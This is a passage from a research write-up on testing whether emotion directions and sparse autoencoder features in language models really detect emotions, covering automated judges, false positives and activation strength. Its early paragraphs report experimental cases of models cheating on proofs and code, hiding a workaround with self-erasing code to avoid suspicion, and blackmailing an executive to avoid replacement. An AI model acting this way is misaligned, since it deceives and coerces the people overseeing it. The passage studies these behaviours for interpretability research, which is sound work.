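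- **Destructive actions.** Pushing the model along positive emotion directions made destructive actions more common, and pushing it along negative ones made them rarer. A direction for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care.
- **Cheating after failure.** The "desperate" score rose while the model struggled with an unprovable statement and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris reads this as a change from having no way forward to having one.
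- **Concealment.** In one episode the model used code that erased itself to hide a workaround, and in another it widened a confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported active autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but no emotion scores.

This evidence favors the situational reading only slightly. "Paranoid" and "perfectionist" might produce caution through different mechanisms. Satisfaction with a wrong proof is normal in people who think they have succeeded, so it isn't anomalous for an emotion concept. The emotion scores missing from the concealment episodes could support or undercut the situational reading. Peiris argues that a single mechanism explains all three cases, but "the model follows the situation" could fit almost any result unless someone specifies the situations beforehand.

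The proposed tests would apply both kinds of detector to the same episodes. If emotion scores stay flat while the concealment features are active, the emotion directions don't capture something important. Peiris argues that if features associated with cheating become active before or together with "desperate", then desperation is correlated with the situation but doesn't cause the cheating. A third test would measure how closely the concealment features align with the emotion directions. The system card reports a cosine similarity of about 0.13 between a feature for risky code and its nearest emotion directions, and Peiris wants the same figure for the concealment features. A similarity of 0.13 is small, but two random vectors in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's would typically have a similarity of only about 0.015.

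In these tests, flat emotion scores during concealment would show that the directions miss something, but not that they respond when no emotion is present. The Tylenol method could test for this off-target activation directly by changing only the number, from 40 to 1, in a sentence such as "The scheduling program has {N} free slots left for this week's jobs". If the "desperate" score rises as the number falls, narrowing options can activate the direction without a desperate person. Autoencoder features for constraints or failed attempts could help find more passages of this kind in ordinary documents.

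Sofroniew and colleagues have a good reply to part of the objection, because their broad definition leads them to expect a response to an eviction notice. They also show that the directions affect behavior. In one test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive over an affair to avoid being replaced, and it did so in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised this to 72% and made the model's reasoning more frantic, which fits the emotional reading. Adding "calm" at the same strength reduced the blackmail rate to zero.

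Peiris points to programming tasks with a less clear result. Adding "desperate" made cheating more common without visible desperation in the text. Subtracting "calm" also made cheating more common, but it produced outbursts in capital letters. If a direction mixes desperation with narrowing options, adding it changes both, so steering experiments can't establish which one caused the cheating.

Steering also doesn't measure false positives, because a direction could strongly influence whether a model blackmails someone and still score high on every nearly full calendar. The broad definition doesn't settle which of those scores are errors, since a full calendar can make some people desperate. The tester has to decide before seeing the scores whether a situation counts when it affects no one in the text. Because people will reasonably disagree, it makes sense to report two false positive rates,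 one that counts activations on such situations as errors and one that leaves those passages out.

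## Scoring a feature's interpretation automatically

Every test so far needs someone to read passages and decide whether they contain the emotion. People can do this for one fear direction, but a sparse autoencoder may have millions of features, all unlabeled. Researchers therefore use one language model, the explainer, to read passages that activate a feature and write a label such as "fear", and another, the judge, to test how well the label fits. An emotion direction already has a label, so it needs only the judge.

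### Four ways to use a judge

| Method | What the judge gets | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | A predicted activation for every token |
| Detection | The label and several passages | Which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with highlighted tokens | Which passages have the right tokens highlighted |
| Rubric | The label and an activating passage with highlighted tokens | A grade from 0 to 3 |

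**Simulation** is the oldest of the four. Bills and colleagues introduced it for single neurons in 2023. The judge predicts activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A July 2024 EleutherAI post on open-source automated interpretability notes that overly broad labels can still score well in simulation. For example, a feature might activate on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only the word "stop", the judge will predict activity at every "stop" and can still achieve a high correlation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores scored below average on purity, a measure of whether strong activations occur only on the labeled concept.

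**Detection** uses whole passages, which makes it much cheaper. In EleutherAI's version, which Paulo and colleagues also used in a 2024 paper, the tester does the following:

1. Divide the activating passages into ten groups by strength and draw five from each.
2. Add twenty random passages on which the feature is silent.
3. Shuffle them, show the judge five at a time with the label, and ask which ones activate the feature.
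4. Average the judge's accuracy on the activating passages and its accuracy on the silent ones.

The last step matters because a judge that answered yes for all seventy passages would be right 71% of the time. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that *SAEBench*, a benchmark for autoencoders, uses plain accuracy. Its score therefore depends partly on the mix of passages. Detection also can't show which words activated the feature, so a feature that responds to the names of characters in horror stories could pass as a fear feature.

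**Fuzzing** tests whether an interpretation identifies the tokens that activate a feature. The tester takes seventy passages that activate the feature, then highlights the activating tokens in fifty of them and random non-activating tokens in the other twenty. Since all seventy passages activate the feature, fuzzing doesn't test how the feature responds to other text. The task was also too hard for EleutherAI's judge, Llama 3 70B, which failed to recognize the wrongly highlighted passages.

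**The rubric** comes from Templeton and colleagues, who had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features. In paraphrase, the grades are:

- 0: The label has nothing to do with the passage.
- 1: The label fits the passage only vaguely, or fits a part of it far from the highlighted words.
- 2: The label fits the highlighted words loosely, or fits other words near them.
- 3: The label clearly describes the highlighted words.

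They checked some of the grades by hand, and they chose features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, to make the grading more reliable. Emotions are harder to grade this way. If a fear feature activates on the comma after a frightening clause, the judge may give a 2 because the comma itself isn't frightening, even though the activation can be correct. The tester should decide in advance whether a 2 counts as fear being present.

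### Why sensitivity needs separate text

All of the rubric's passages come from places where the feature is active, so the share that contain fear estimates the feature's specificity. The passages must be a random sample of activations. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations matched the labels best, so sampling only the top passages would make a feature look more specific than it is.

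A sample of activating passages can't be used to measure sensitivity, because it leaves out any frightened text on which the feature was inactive. Measuring sensitivity requires frightened text chosen without regard to the feature. Templeton and colleagues found it difficult to produce such text without bias. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages.

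In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features activate on texts similar to those that already activate them, using a method that needs no labels and works for thousands of features. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested the method on an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

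Poor writing by GPT doesn't seem to explain the misses. Human readers, who weren't told where each text came from, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples used as a control. One known cause is that a general feature, such as one for math, can fail to activate when a more specific feature, such as one for algebra, is active. A fear feature might fail to activate on text about stage fright for the same reason.

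This method tests only part of whether a feature detects an emotion. If a feature labeled "fear" activates only on reviews of horror films, GPT will write more such reviews, and the feature may get a perfect score but still miss a frightened post on a health forum. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and features that often stopped activating when a passage was cut to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. For an autoencoder of this size, these exclusions removed 79% of the features, probably including any emotion features that depend on a long build-up.

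To measure a feature's sensitivity to fear itself, someone who hasn't seen the passages that activate it should collect several kinds of text that express fear. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) assembled 9,870 texts with emotion labels from their writers for *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, and these would be a good start.

A model can also write test passages from the label alone. Puri and colleagues do this to measure what they call clarity, which is how well the feature's activations on these passages separate from its activations on random natural text. If the passages don't activate the feature, the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was third-person singular verbs. Text written from that label didn't activate the feature. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, so someone labeling it quickly could also have mistaken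 it for a "hatred" feature.

### How the choice of negatives decides the score

Suppose an explainer labels a feature "fear", but the feature responds to danger words. A tester collects 100 passages about frightened people, 100 random passages without fear, and 100 technical passages that contain danger words but no fear. The judge uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature.

| Passages | Prediction from "fear" | Feature active | Feature silent |
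|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened people | Active | 96 | 4 |
| Random, no fear | Silent | 1 | 99 |
| Danger words, no fear | Silent | 70 | 30 |

The prediction is right for 195 of 200 passages (97.5%) when the negatives are the random passages, and 99% of the passages that activate the feature contain fear. When the negatives are the danger-word passages, the prediction is right for only 126 of 200 (63%), and 58% of the activating passages contain fear. Random negatives seldom reveal this kind of error because few of them contain the trigger. If one in 200 ordinary passages contains a danger word, 100 random passages have a 61% chance of including none.

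The same table can test a rival label. If the frightened passages also contain danger words, the label "danger words" predicts 265 of the 300 passages correctly, compared with 225 for "fear".

Even a test with hard negatives can hide the error if it selects them by activation. EleutherAI's procedure accepts a passage as a negative only if the feature does not activate on it. Applied to the danger-word passages, that rule would discard the 70 false positives and keep the other 30, and "fear" would score 126 out of 130. An off-target test needs negatives chosen by their content, before anyone looks at the activations.

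EleutherAI also tried taking negative examples from passages that activate similar features, but cautioned that this didn't properly account for features that are active together. This is a serious problem for emotions. Shu and colleagues found that the activation strengths of anger and disgust features had an average correlation of 0.48 across texts, so a passage that activates a disgust feature may also be a good example of anger.

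EleutherAI describes a low-compute test for single-word triggers. It places a word that activates the feature among 19 random tokens and checks whether the feature is still active. If a fear feature activates on "panic" there, it doesn't depend on a frightening context. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers were independent of context by this test.

A feature can also be scored without a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that activates only other features, and asked it to find the intruder. On 105 features, humans found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. This is good evidence that a model can replace people at recognizing whether passages belong together.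 But the method doesn't test whether a label is correct, so a feature for danger words could get an excellent score even if it were labeled "fear".

### Where judges go wrong on emotion

The judge can make the same mistake as the feature. If a fear feature activates on a warning about high voltage and the judge takes the warning for fear, the false positive disappears from the results. Let $r$ be the share of activating passages in which the judge reports fear, $a$ the share of truly frightened passages that it recognizes, and $b$ the share of passages without fear that it wrongly calls frightened. The true specificity $p$ satisfies $r=pa+(1-p)b$, so

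$$p=\frac{r-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose the judge reports fear in 60% of the activating passages and in 95% of passages that do express fear. If it also reports fear in 30% of passages that describe danger but no fear, and the feature's false positives are mostly of that kind, the true specificity is only 46%. A tester who measured the judge's errors on recipes, and found fear reported in only 1% of them, would calculate 63%. So the judge's false-positive rate, $b$, has to be measured on passages that resemble the feature's likely false positives.

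Highlighting the words where a feature activates can bias the judge toward the label being tested. Nothing in "The patient moved to ward 6" is frightening, but a judge grading the label "fear" with "ward" highlighted may associate the word with serious illness. It's safer to ask first whether the plain passage contains fear, then show the highlighting and ask whether it marks where the fear is. The tester can also highlight random words in some passages. If those passages get equally high grades, either the highlighting isn't affecting the grades or the judge is justifying the label for whatever words are highlighted.

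A broad label can fit almost any passage, so it may tell us little about a feature even if it fits most of the feature's activating passages. Suppose "emotional intensity, tension or important events" fits 95% of activating passages and 60% of random ones, while "fear" fits 55% of activating passages and 1% of random ones. "Fear" is then far more informative. Under the rubric's lowest grade, the judge compares the passage with typical internet text, but has to guess what typical text is like. Grading random passages with the same label measures how often the label fits typical text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead instructs its judge to be strict with vague labels such as "important words" and with labels that only describe the topic of the sentence.

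Using one family of models for every step can conceal errors too. Claude wrote the stories from which Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion directions. If Claude also wrote and judged the test passages, all three steps could rely on the same signs of fear, such as racing hearts and trembling hands. Puri and colleagues warn that biases in the model that writes and rates their test texts can affect the evaluation. A tester can have two model families each write half of the passages, have both judge all of them, and add some text written by people. If the results vary by writer or judge, the tester should report them separately for each.

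### Automated scoring of emotion features so far

Studies of emotion features have mostly selected the features without scoring their labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started with up to ten associated words for each of 26 emotions and collected every feature that any of these words activated. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this produced an English "emotion space" of 8,249 features, about half of the autoencoder's features. They deliberately favored broad coverage, so membership in this space is very weak evidence that a feature represents an emotion.

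Shu and colleagues were much more selective. They chose features that were highly active on texts about one of six emotions and that changed the model's answer when removed, which left about 250 per autoencoder setting. On texts without the words most closely tied to each label, adjusting the strength of these features still raised the average F1 score for emotion recognition from 0.54 to 0.65. That makes a purely lexical explanation less likely. But every text expressed one of the six emotions, and the prompt asked which emotion the text implied. The selection therefore shows that a feature helps distinguish one emotion from another, but doesn't show whether it stays inactive on non-emotional text such as a tax form. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* did require its features to be nearly inactive on a small set of neutral texts, but that screen can't replace a test on hard negatives.

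Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to automated scoring of emotion features. They had one language model rate, from 1 to 10, how well the 25 tokens a feature most promotes match an emotion. They then added the feature's vector to the activations of the model being studied while it was writing, and had five language models from other companies choose which emotion the output expressed.

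The two kinds of score often didn't match. A feature that promotes "comedy" and "comedian" scored 10 out of 10, but the text it produced was mostly classified as embarrassed. A feature rated only 7 produced text that the judges unanimously classified as awe. Some features that had responded most strongly to emotional scenes were about settings. The feature for boredom scenes promoted "wait" and "patience", and the one for excitement scenes promoted "festival" and "concert".

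As controls, the experiment included two features chosen without regard to emotion, and one of them made the model write incoherent text. The judges labeled that text "confusion" in six of seven samples. They had to pick one of twelve emotions and could not answer "none", an option that a test for off-target activation needs.

These scores also concern what a feature makes the model write, which may differ from what activates it. To measure false positives, the same panel would have to read a mix of passages that do and don't activate the feature.

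### Checking the judge

Before relying on a judge for thousands of passages, a tester can compare it with people on a few hundred.

1. Give the people and the judge the same definition of the emotion, fixed in advance.
2. Draw passages from the feature's activations, from random text and from hard negatives. Remove the scores and the highlighting.
3. Have at least two people label every passage independently, without seeing the judge's answers. If they can't agree with each other, the definition needs work, and no judge can fix that.
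4. Compare the judge with the people separately for each kind of passage, to obtain the $a$ and $b$ in the correction above.
5. Give the judge shuffled labels as a control.
6. Repeat the scoring with new passages and with a judge from another model family.

Raw agreement is misleading when the emotion is rare. Suppose people find fear in 30 of 300 passages and the judge also finds it in 30, but only 15 are the same passages. They agree on 270 passages, or 90%, although the judge missed half of the fear. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

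$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Here $p_e$ is $0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$, so kappa is only 0.44. Presa and de Oliveira report values of a related statistic for several judges, Fleiss's kappa, from 0.28 to 0.77 depending on the task. The lowest came from asking whether text that showed an emotion through scenes and imagery "primarily" expressed it.

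Even closely related models often disagree about borderline passages. Puri and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on a three-point relevance scale. The smaller model gave the same rating for 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated irrelevant to the label and 79% of those it rated clearly relevant, but only 45% of those in between. Their purity score excludes this middle group, which could make an emotion feature look purer than it is. For emotions, the group would contain many of the passages that matter most, such as descriptions of danger that don't mention anyone being afraid.

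Rescoring a feature with shuffled labels shows how much of its score depends on the label. EleutherAI ran this control by giving its judge a random label for each feature. For emotions, it helps to test labels both distant from and close to the original. If "gardening" fits the passages that activate a "fear" feature nearly as well as "fear" does, the judge's scoring is too lenient. If "danger" or "surprise" fits them as well as "fear", the test has not established which label is right.

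The final step matters because scores for single features are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation due to stable differences between features. Detection was the most stable method overall. Its reliability was 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other when they only reworded the labels, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew new passages from the same corpus. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, at 0.24 and 0.27.

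Averaging over several draws makes the scores more reliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, detection would need 5 draws on the first model and 14 on the second to reach a reliability of 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend. Their passages were only 32 tokens long. Longer passages might give steadier results for emotions, which often depend on what happened several sentences earlier.

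Even a well-validated score applies to only one autoencoder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) retrained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. In the five models where the effect they studied was strongest, only 47% to 63% of the features had a close match in another run. Someone who switches to a new autoencoder has to find the fear feature again, if there is one, and repeat the tests.

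## How specificity changes with activation strength

A feature's specificity score averages over strong and weak activations, which can differ greatly in specificity. A fear feature's strong activations might nearly all be on fear-related text while most of its activations overall are on unrelated text, because strong activations are rare.

Templeton and colleagues measured how specificity changes with activation strength for four Claude 3 Sonnet features, labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus graded activations against these labels from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match), and the researchers plotted the distribution of grades at each activation level. Opus judged the strongest activations of all four features highly consistent with their labels. The grades fell as the activations weakened, a pattern Anthropic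 had already seen in a small one-layer model.

Many of the weak activations were still related to the label. The bridge feature responded weakly to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. All four features have simple meanings, so other features may behave differently. A fear feature might lose specificity sooner as activation weakens, since "fear" is harder to define than "bridge".

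### Why weak activations might fit the label less well

Templeton and colleagues suggest five explanations but don't test them against one another. For a fear feature, these experiments could help separate them:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength represents the model's confidence that fear is present | Add a sentence that makes an ambiguous passage clearly frightening or clearly harmless | The activation rises after the frightening sentence and disappears after the harmless one |
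| The feature responds weakly to related ideas | Make it unmistakable that a passage is about a related idea, such as shyness | The activation stays weak but doesn't disappear |
| The autoencoder separates concepts imperfectly | Retrain it from other starting points and with other designs | The weak activations move to different passages |
| Other features interfere | Calculate how much each of them contributes to the activation | Unrelated features supply most of it |
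| The label is slightly wrong | Write a new label from activations of every strength, and grade new passages | The new label fits both weak and strong activations |

Suppose a fear feature is weakly active on "Someone was sitting in the parked car outside her house." If the weak activation reflects uncertainty about whether the passage is frightening, adding "It was her sister, early for lunch" should turn the feature off. If the feature also responds weakly to shyness, adding detail to a passage about a shy person wouldn't turn it off, because the detail would only make the shyness clearer.

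Interference can occur because a model has more features than dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. The autoencoder's own equations allow a tester to estimate it. The decoder approximates the activation as $x\approx b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j f_j d_j$, where $d_j$ is the vector of feature $j$, $f_j$ is its value, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. Substituting this into the encoder gives

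$$w_i\cdot x+b_i\approx b_i+w_i\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j f_j\,(w_i\cdot d_j).$$

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. If a feature for legal citations supplies most of a weak fear activation, interference is the likely cause. Interference in the language model itself should reappear with a retrained autoencoder, but a flaw in one particular autoencoder should not.

The label "transit infrastructure" may be too narrow, which might explain why the transit feature responds to through-holes. Tunnels, ferries, wormholes and through-holes are all ways of getting something across or through. But a broader label will fit more passages, so the tester would have to check that it doesn't also fit random text.

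### Most activations are weak

Critics of the experiment object to naming a feature after its strongest activations when most of its activations are weak. One critic reads the published chart as showing that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature occurs on text that Claude graded as irrelevant to the bridge. Anthropic's feature browser also shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength, so a few strong activations get as much space as a very large number of weak ones.

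The table divides a hypothetical fear feature's activations into four equal intervals of strength, from zero to the feature's maximum. The last two columns show the results when a tester ignores all activations below each interval.

| Strength, as a share of the maximum | Share of activations | Specificity | Specificity from this strength up | Share of correct activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
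| 0–25% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 100% |
| 25–50% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 50–75% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 15% |
| 75–100% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3% |

Let $n_k$ be the share of activations in interval $k$, $p_k$ their specificity, and $a_k$ their average strength, which is taken here to be the middle of the interval. There are three ways to average the same data:

$$\frac14\sum_k p_k=0.61,\qquad \sum_k n_kp_k=0.28,\qquad \frac{\sum_k n_ka_kp_k}{\sum_k n_ka_k}=0.40.$$

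The average by activation is 0.28, which is the chance that fear is present at a randomly chosen token where the feature is active. This is the relevant figure for anyone who treats every nonzero value as a detection.

The strength-weighted average, 0.40, is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on text containing fear. It suits a tester who sums the feature's values over a document. It also suits a researcher who wants to know what the feature mostly contributes to the model, if that contribution is proportional to strength.

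The average by interval, 0.61, is the share of fear examples a reader would see if each interval supplied the same number of examples. It doesn't give the chance of fear in a natural sample of activations, and it would change if the tester used five intervals instead of four.

Someone who uses a threshold needs the fourth column of the table instead. Ignoring activations below half the maximum raises specificity from 0.28 to 0.83 but also discards 85% of the correct ones. Sensitivity could be even lower than the remaining 15%, because these percentages exclude frightened text on which the feature was never active.

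Equal samples from each interval are still useful for drawing the curve. A random sample of 1,000 activations would include only about ten from the top interval, so the specificity there would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Sampling 250 activations from each interval would reduce that error to 1.4 points. The tester can then weight the intervals by their shares of activations to recover the overall specificity of 0.28, with a standard error of 2.1 points instead of the 1.4 from a random sample.

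The curve, like any specificity figure, depends on the base rate. If the odds of fear were a tenth as high and nothing else changed, the four specificities would fall from 20% to 2%, from 50% to 9%, from 80% to 29%, and from 95% to 66%.

### Whether the weak activations matter

Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most, and that very weak ones probably don't mean much. They report that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

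This is a reasonable answer for someone studying what drives the model's behavior, though activation strength is an imperfect guide to a feature's influence. In one of their examples, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect. Their steering experiments also provide little evidence about what a weak activation does, since Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum.

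Someone using the feature as a detector can disregard weak activations only if they apply a threshold. Without one, a weak activation on a tax form is a false positive, whether or not it affects the model's next word.

#### Evidence from neurons

Several recent studies have looked at how strongly individual neurons activate. Neurons are the units in each layer whose outputs are added to the residual stream. Unlike an autoencoder feature, a neuron can take large negative values as well as positive ones.

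Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its weak neuron activations. This model uses only some of its neurons for each token. When the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of those and set the rest to zero, prediction loss increased by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe precisely.

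The results support Templeton and colleagues' reply, but the removal test compares different neurons on the same token, while a strength curve compares one feature's activations on different tokens. The share of neurons needed also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest 37.9%, so weaker activations appear to matter more in Gemma than in the Qwen model.

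Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that roughly another 7% have two related jobs. The estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend heavily on how far down the weak activations one looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, much as the bridge feature responds weakly to other landmarks. This fits the explanation that weak activations reflect related ideas.

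Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it used only earlier text. Similarly, a tester who finds weak fear activations on bland passages could check which words the model predicts next before calling the activations errors.

These estimates are far more favorable to neurons than the 2024 results of Templeton and colleagues, who found randomly chosen neurons significantly less specific than randomly chosen autoencoder features. The two studies used different models and grading methods, so they don't directly contradict each other.

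Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't estimate how often a neuron would mislead someone who uses it as a detector, because they measured what neurons add to the output, and a neuron can add the same thing in response to very different texts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. If someone labeled this neuron "Gospels" from its activating text, its activation on the password-cracking text would look like a false positive.

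Weaker activations may also represent a different concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared examples from the bottom, middle and top of individual neurons' activation ranges and found that the subject of the text changed with activation strength. In a broader analysis of seven neurons that each responded to several concepts, most had limited overlap between the concepts' ranges. If a fear feature worked this way, its middle range might represent surprise. Or its specificity to fear could peak in the middle range, and then no single threshold would isolate fear. The evidence that the subject changes comes from a few selected examples, so it is a reason to plot specificity across the whole activation range, but not to assume that it peaks in the middle.

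These findings may not apply to emotion directions, which researchers compute from the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models fit extra concepts into the residual stream by using nearly perpendicular directions, but don't do this with neurons, partly because doing it everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, emotion directions could have more interference at low scores than neurons do. The argument is theoretical, and Linsefors doesn't measure interference in emotion directions.

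### A strength curve for an emotion direction

Almost all of the strongest activations of the four features in Claude matched the features' labels. But in Gemma, Hollowell found a combustion engine patent among the highest-scoring passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". A direction's specificity might therefore rise with its score up to a point and then fall.

A simple model shows how this could happen. It uses the median separation on Gemma, 2.08σ, and a base rate of 1%, as in the earlier example. The table gives the share of texts at each score that contain the emotion, first with normal curves for both groups and then with the earlier heavier-tailed curve for the non-emotional text.

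| Score above the average for non-emotional text | Specificity, normal tails | Specificity, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 2σ | 7% | 9% |
| 3σ | 37% | 26% |
| 4σ | 83% | 25% |
| 5σ | 97% | 9% |
| 6σ | 99.7% | 0.8% |

If the scores of non-emotional texts have heavier tails, a score of 6σ is weaker evidence of emotion than a score of 2σ. Few texts of either kind score that high, but non-emotional texts are 99 times as common. Raising the threshold from 3σ to 5σ would reduce the specificity of scores above it from about 24% to 3%, and the detector would also miss nearly all emotional texts. If the scores of emotional texts had heavy tails too, specificity would fall less, to about 9% at 6σ.

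Only labeled passages can show which column is closer to the truth for a given direction. To plot its curve, a tester could do the following:

1. Divide the scores on a fixed reference corpus into percentile bands, with narrower bands toward both ends. Dividing by the maximum, as in the feature example, doesn't work because a direction has no meaningful zero and one odd token could set the maximum.
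2. Sample the same number of tokens from each band and record the band's average score in standard deviations, since percentiles hide how far apart the extreme scores are.
3. Have readers label the passages blind, as in a corpus sweep, and plot the share that contains the named emotion. Plot separate lines for passages with a different emotion and passages with none.
4. Repeat the plot for words alone and for digits, punctuation and whitespace alone. If specificity falls at the top only for the formatting tokens, they are the likely cause.

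In a corpus as large as Hollowell's, the top 0.01% of scores covers about 2,500 tokens. Judging a random sample of 200 of them would give a much better picture of strong scores than reading the top 20, which came largely from the same few passages for the fear directions.

#### The negative side

Strongly negative scores need their own labels. In the 2023 study by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, GPT-4 could label both ends of the sentiment direction because negative sentiment was the natural opposite of positive. Fear has no such obvious opposite. The method subtracts the average of all 171 emotions, so a strongly negative "afraid" score could come from calm, boredom or pride, or from a kind of document that wasn't used to compute the direction.

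The words that a direction makes less likely in the model's output give some evidence about its negative end. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) lists these words for models that process both text and images. One sadness vector promoted "unchanged", "still" and the Chinese word for loneliness. The words it suppressed most included the Chinese for "immediately" and "most crucial", along with an exclamation mark. These suggest urgency or emphasis more than happiness. The suppressed words don't show which texts would score low on the direction, so a tester would still have to read the low-scoring passages and describe what they have in common before naming the negative end.

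Negative scores can also cancel positive ones when a detector averages over a whole document. If ten tokens in a frightened sentence each score +4 and the next twenty each score −2, the average is zero and the detector misses the fear. Taking the absolute value doesn't solve this, because it counts a strongly negative score as evidence of fear.

Negative scores also matter when choosing a comparison group. If texts about other emotions tend to score below neutral text on the "afraid" direction, comparing frightened stories only with other emotional stories will make the direction look better at detecting fear than it is. Neutral text would score closer to the frightened stories, and more of it would exceed any given threshold.

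## Reducing off-target activation and reporting what remains

Sofroniew and colleagues already try to reduce off-target activation by removing from each direction the main ways in which neutral text varies. A tester can also remove known triggers, average the scores, set a separate threshold for each direction, or ignore weak feature activations. All of these methods can reduce sensitivity, and nobody appears to have measured how much any of them lowers an emotion direction's false positive rate.

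### Removing the components of neutral text

Suppose a model's activations on neutral text differ mainly along a few axes, such as one that separates code from conversation. If the fear direction leans slightly toward that axis, its score will change whenever a text switches to code. To prevent this, the last step of the original recipe removes the principal components of neutral text from the direction. If their variances are $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, researchers remove the first $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

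$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\ge 0.5 .$$

Apart from a change of scale, removing these components from the direction gives the same scores as deleting them from every new activation.

This step made the scores in Claude steadier from token to token without changing the qualitative findings. In Hollowell's replication on Gemma, it removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors. Removing this share of a vector's variance leaves it with about 91% of its length and turns it by about 25 degrees.

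Removing 18% of a random vector's variance would take about 830 of Gemma's 4,608 dimensions. Half the variance of Hollowell's 500 neutral dialogues almost certainly lies in far fewer dimensions, so the emotion vectors overlap with ordinary variation much more than expected by chance. The 18% may therefore include confounds, emotional information, or both.

Cleaning also didn't remove some obvious problems. Hollowell used the cleaned vectors in the sweep where "desperate" and "surprised" scored highly on an engine patent. The large offsets also remained, which isn't surprising because principal components normally describe variation around the average activation, not the average itself.

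Khan and colleagues compared raw and cleaned directions directly in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters:

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling one emotion from the other seven | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine similarity between the emotion-based valence direction and a sentiment direction (tweets) | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
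| Accuracy of a sentiment classifier using all eight scores (tweets) | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| The same for movie reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

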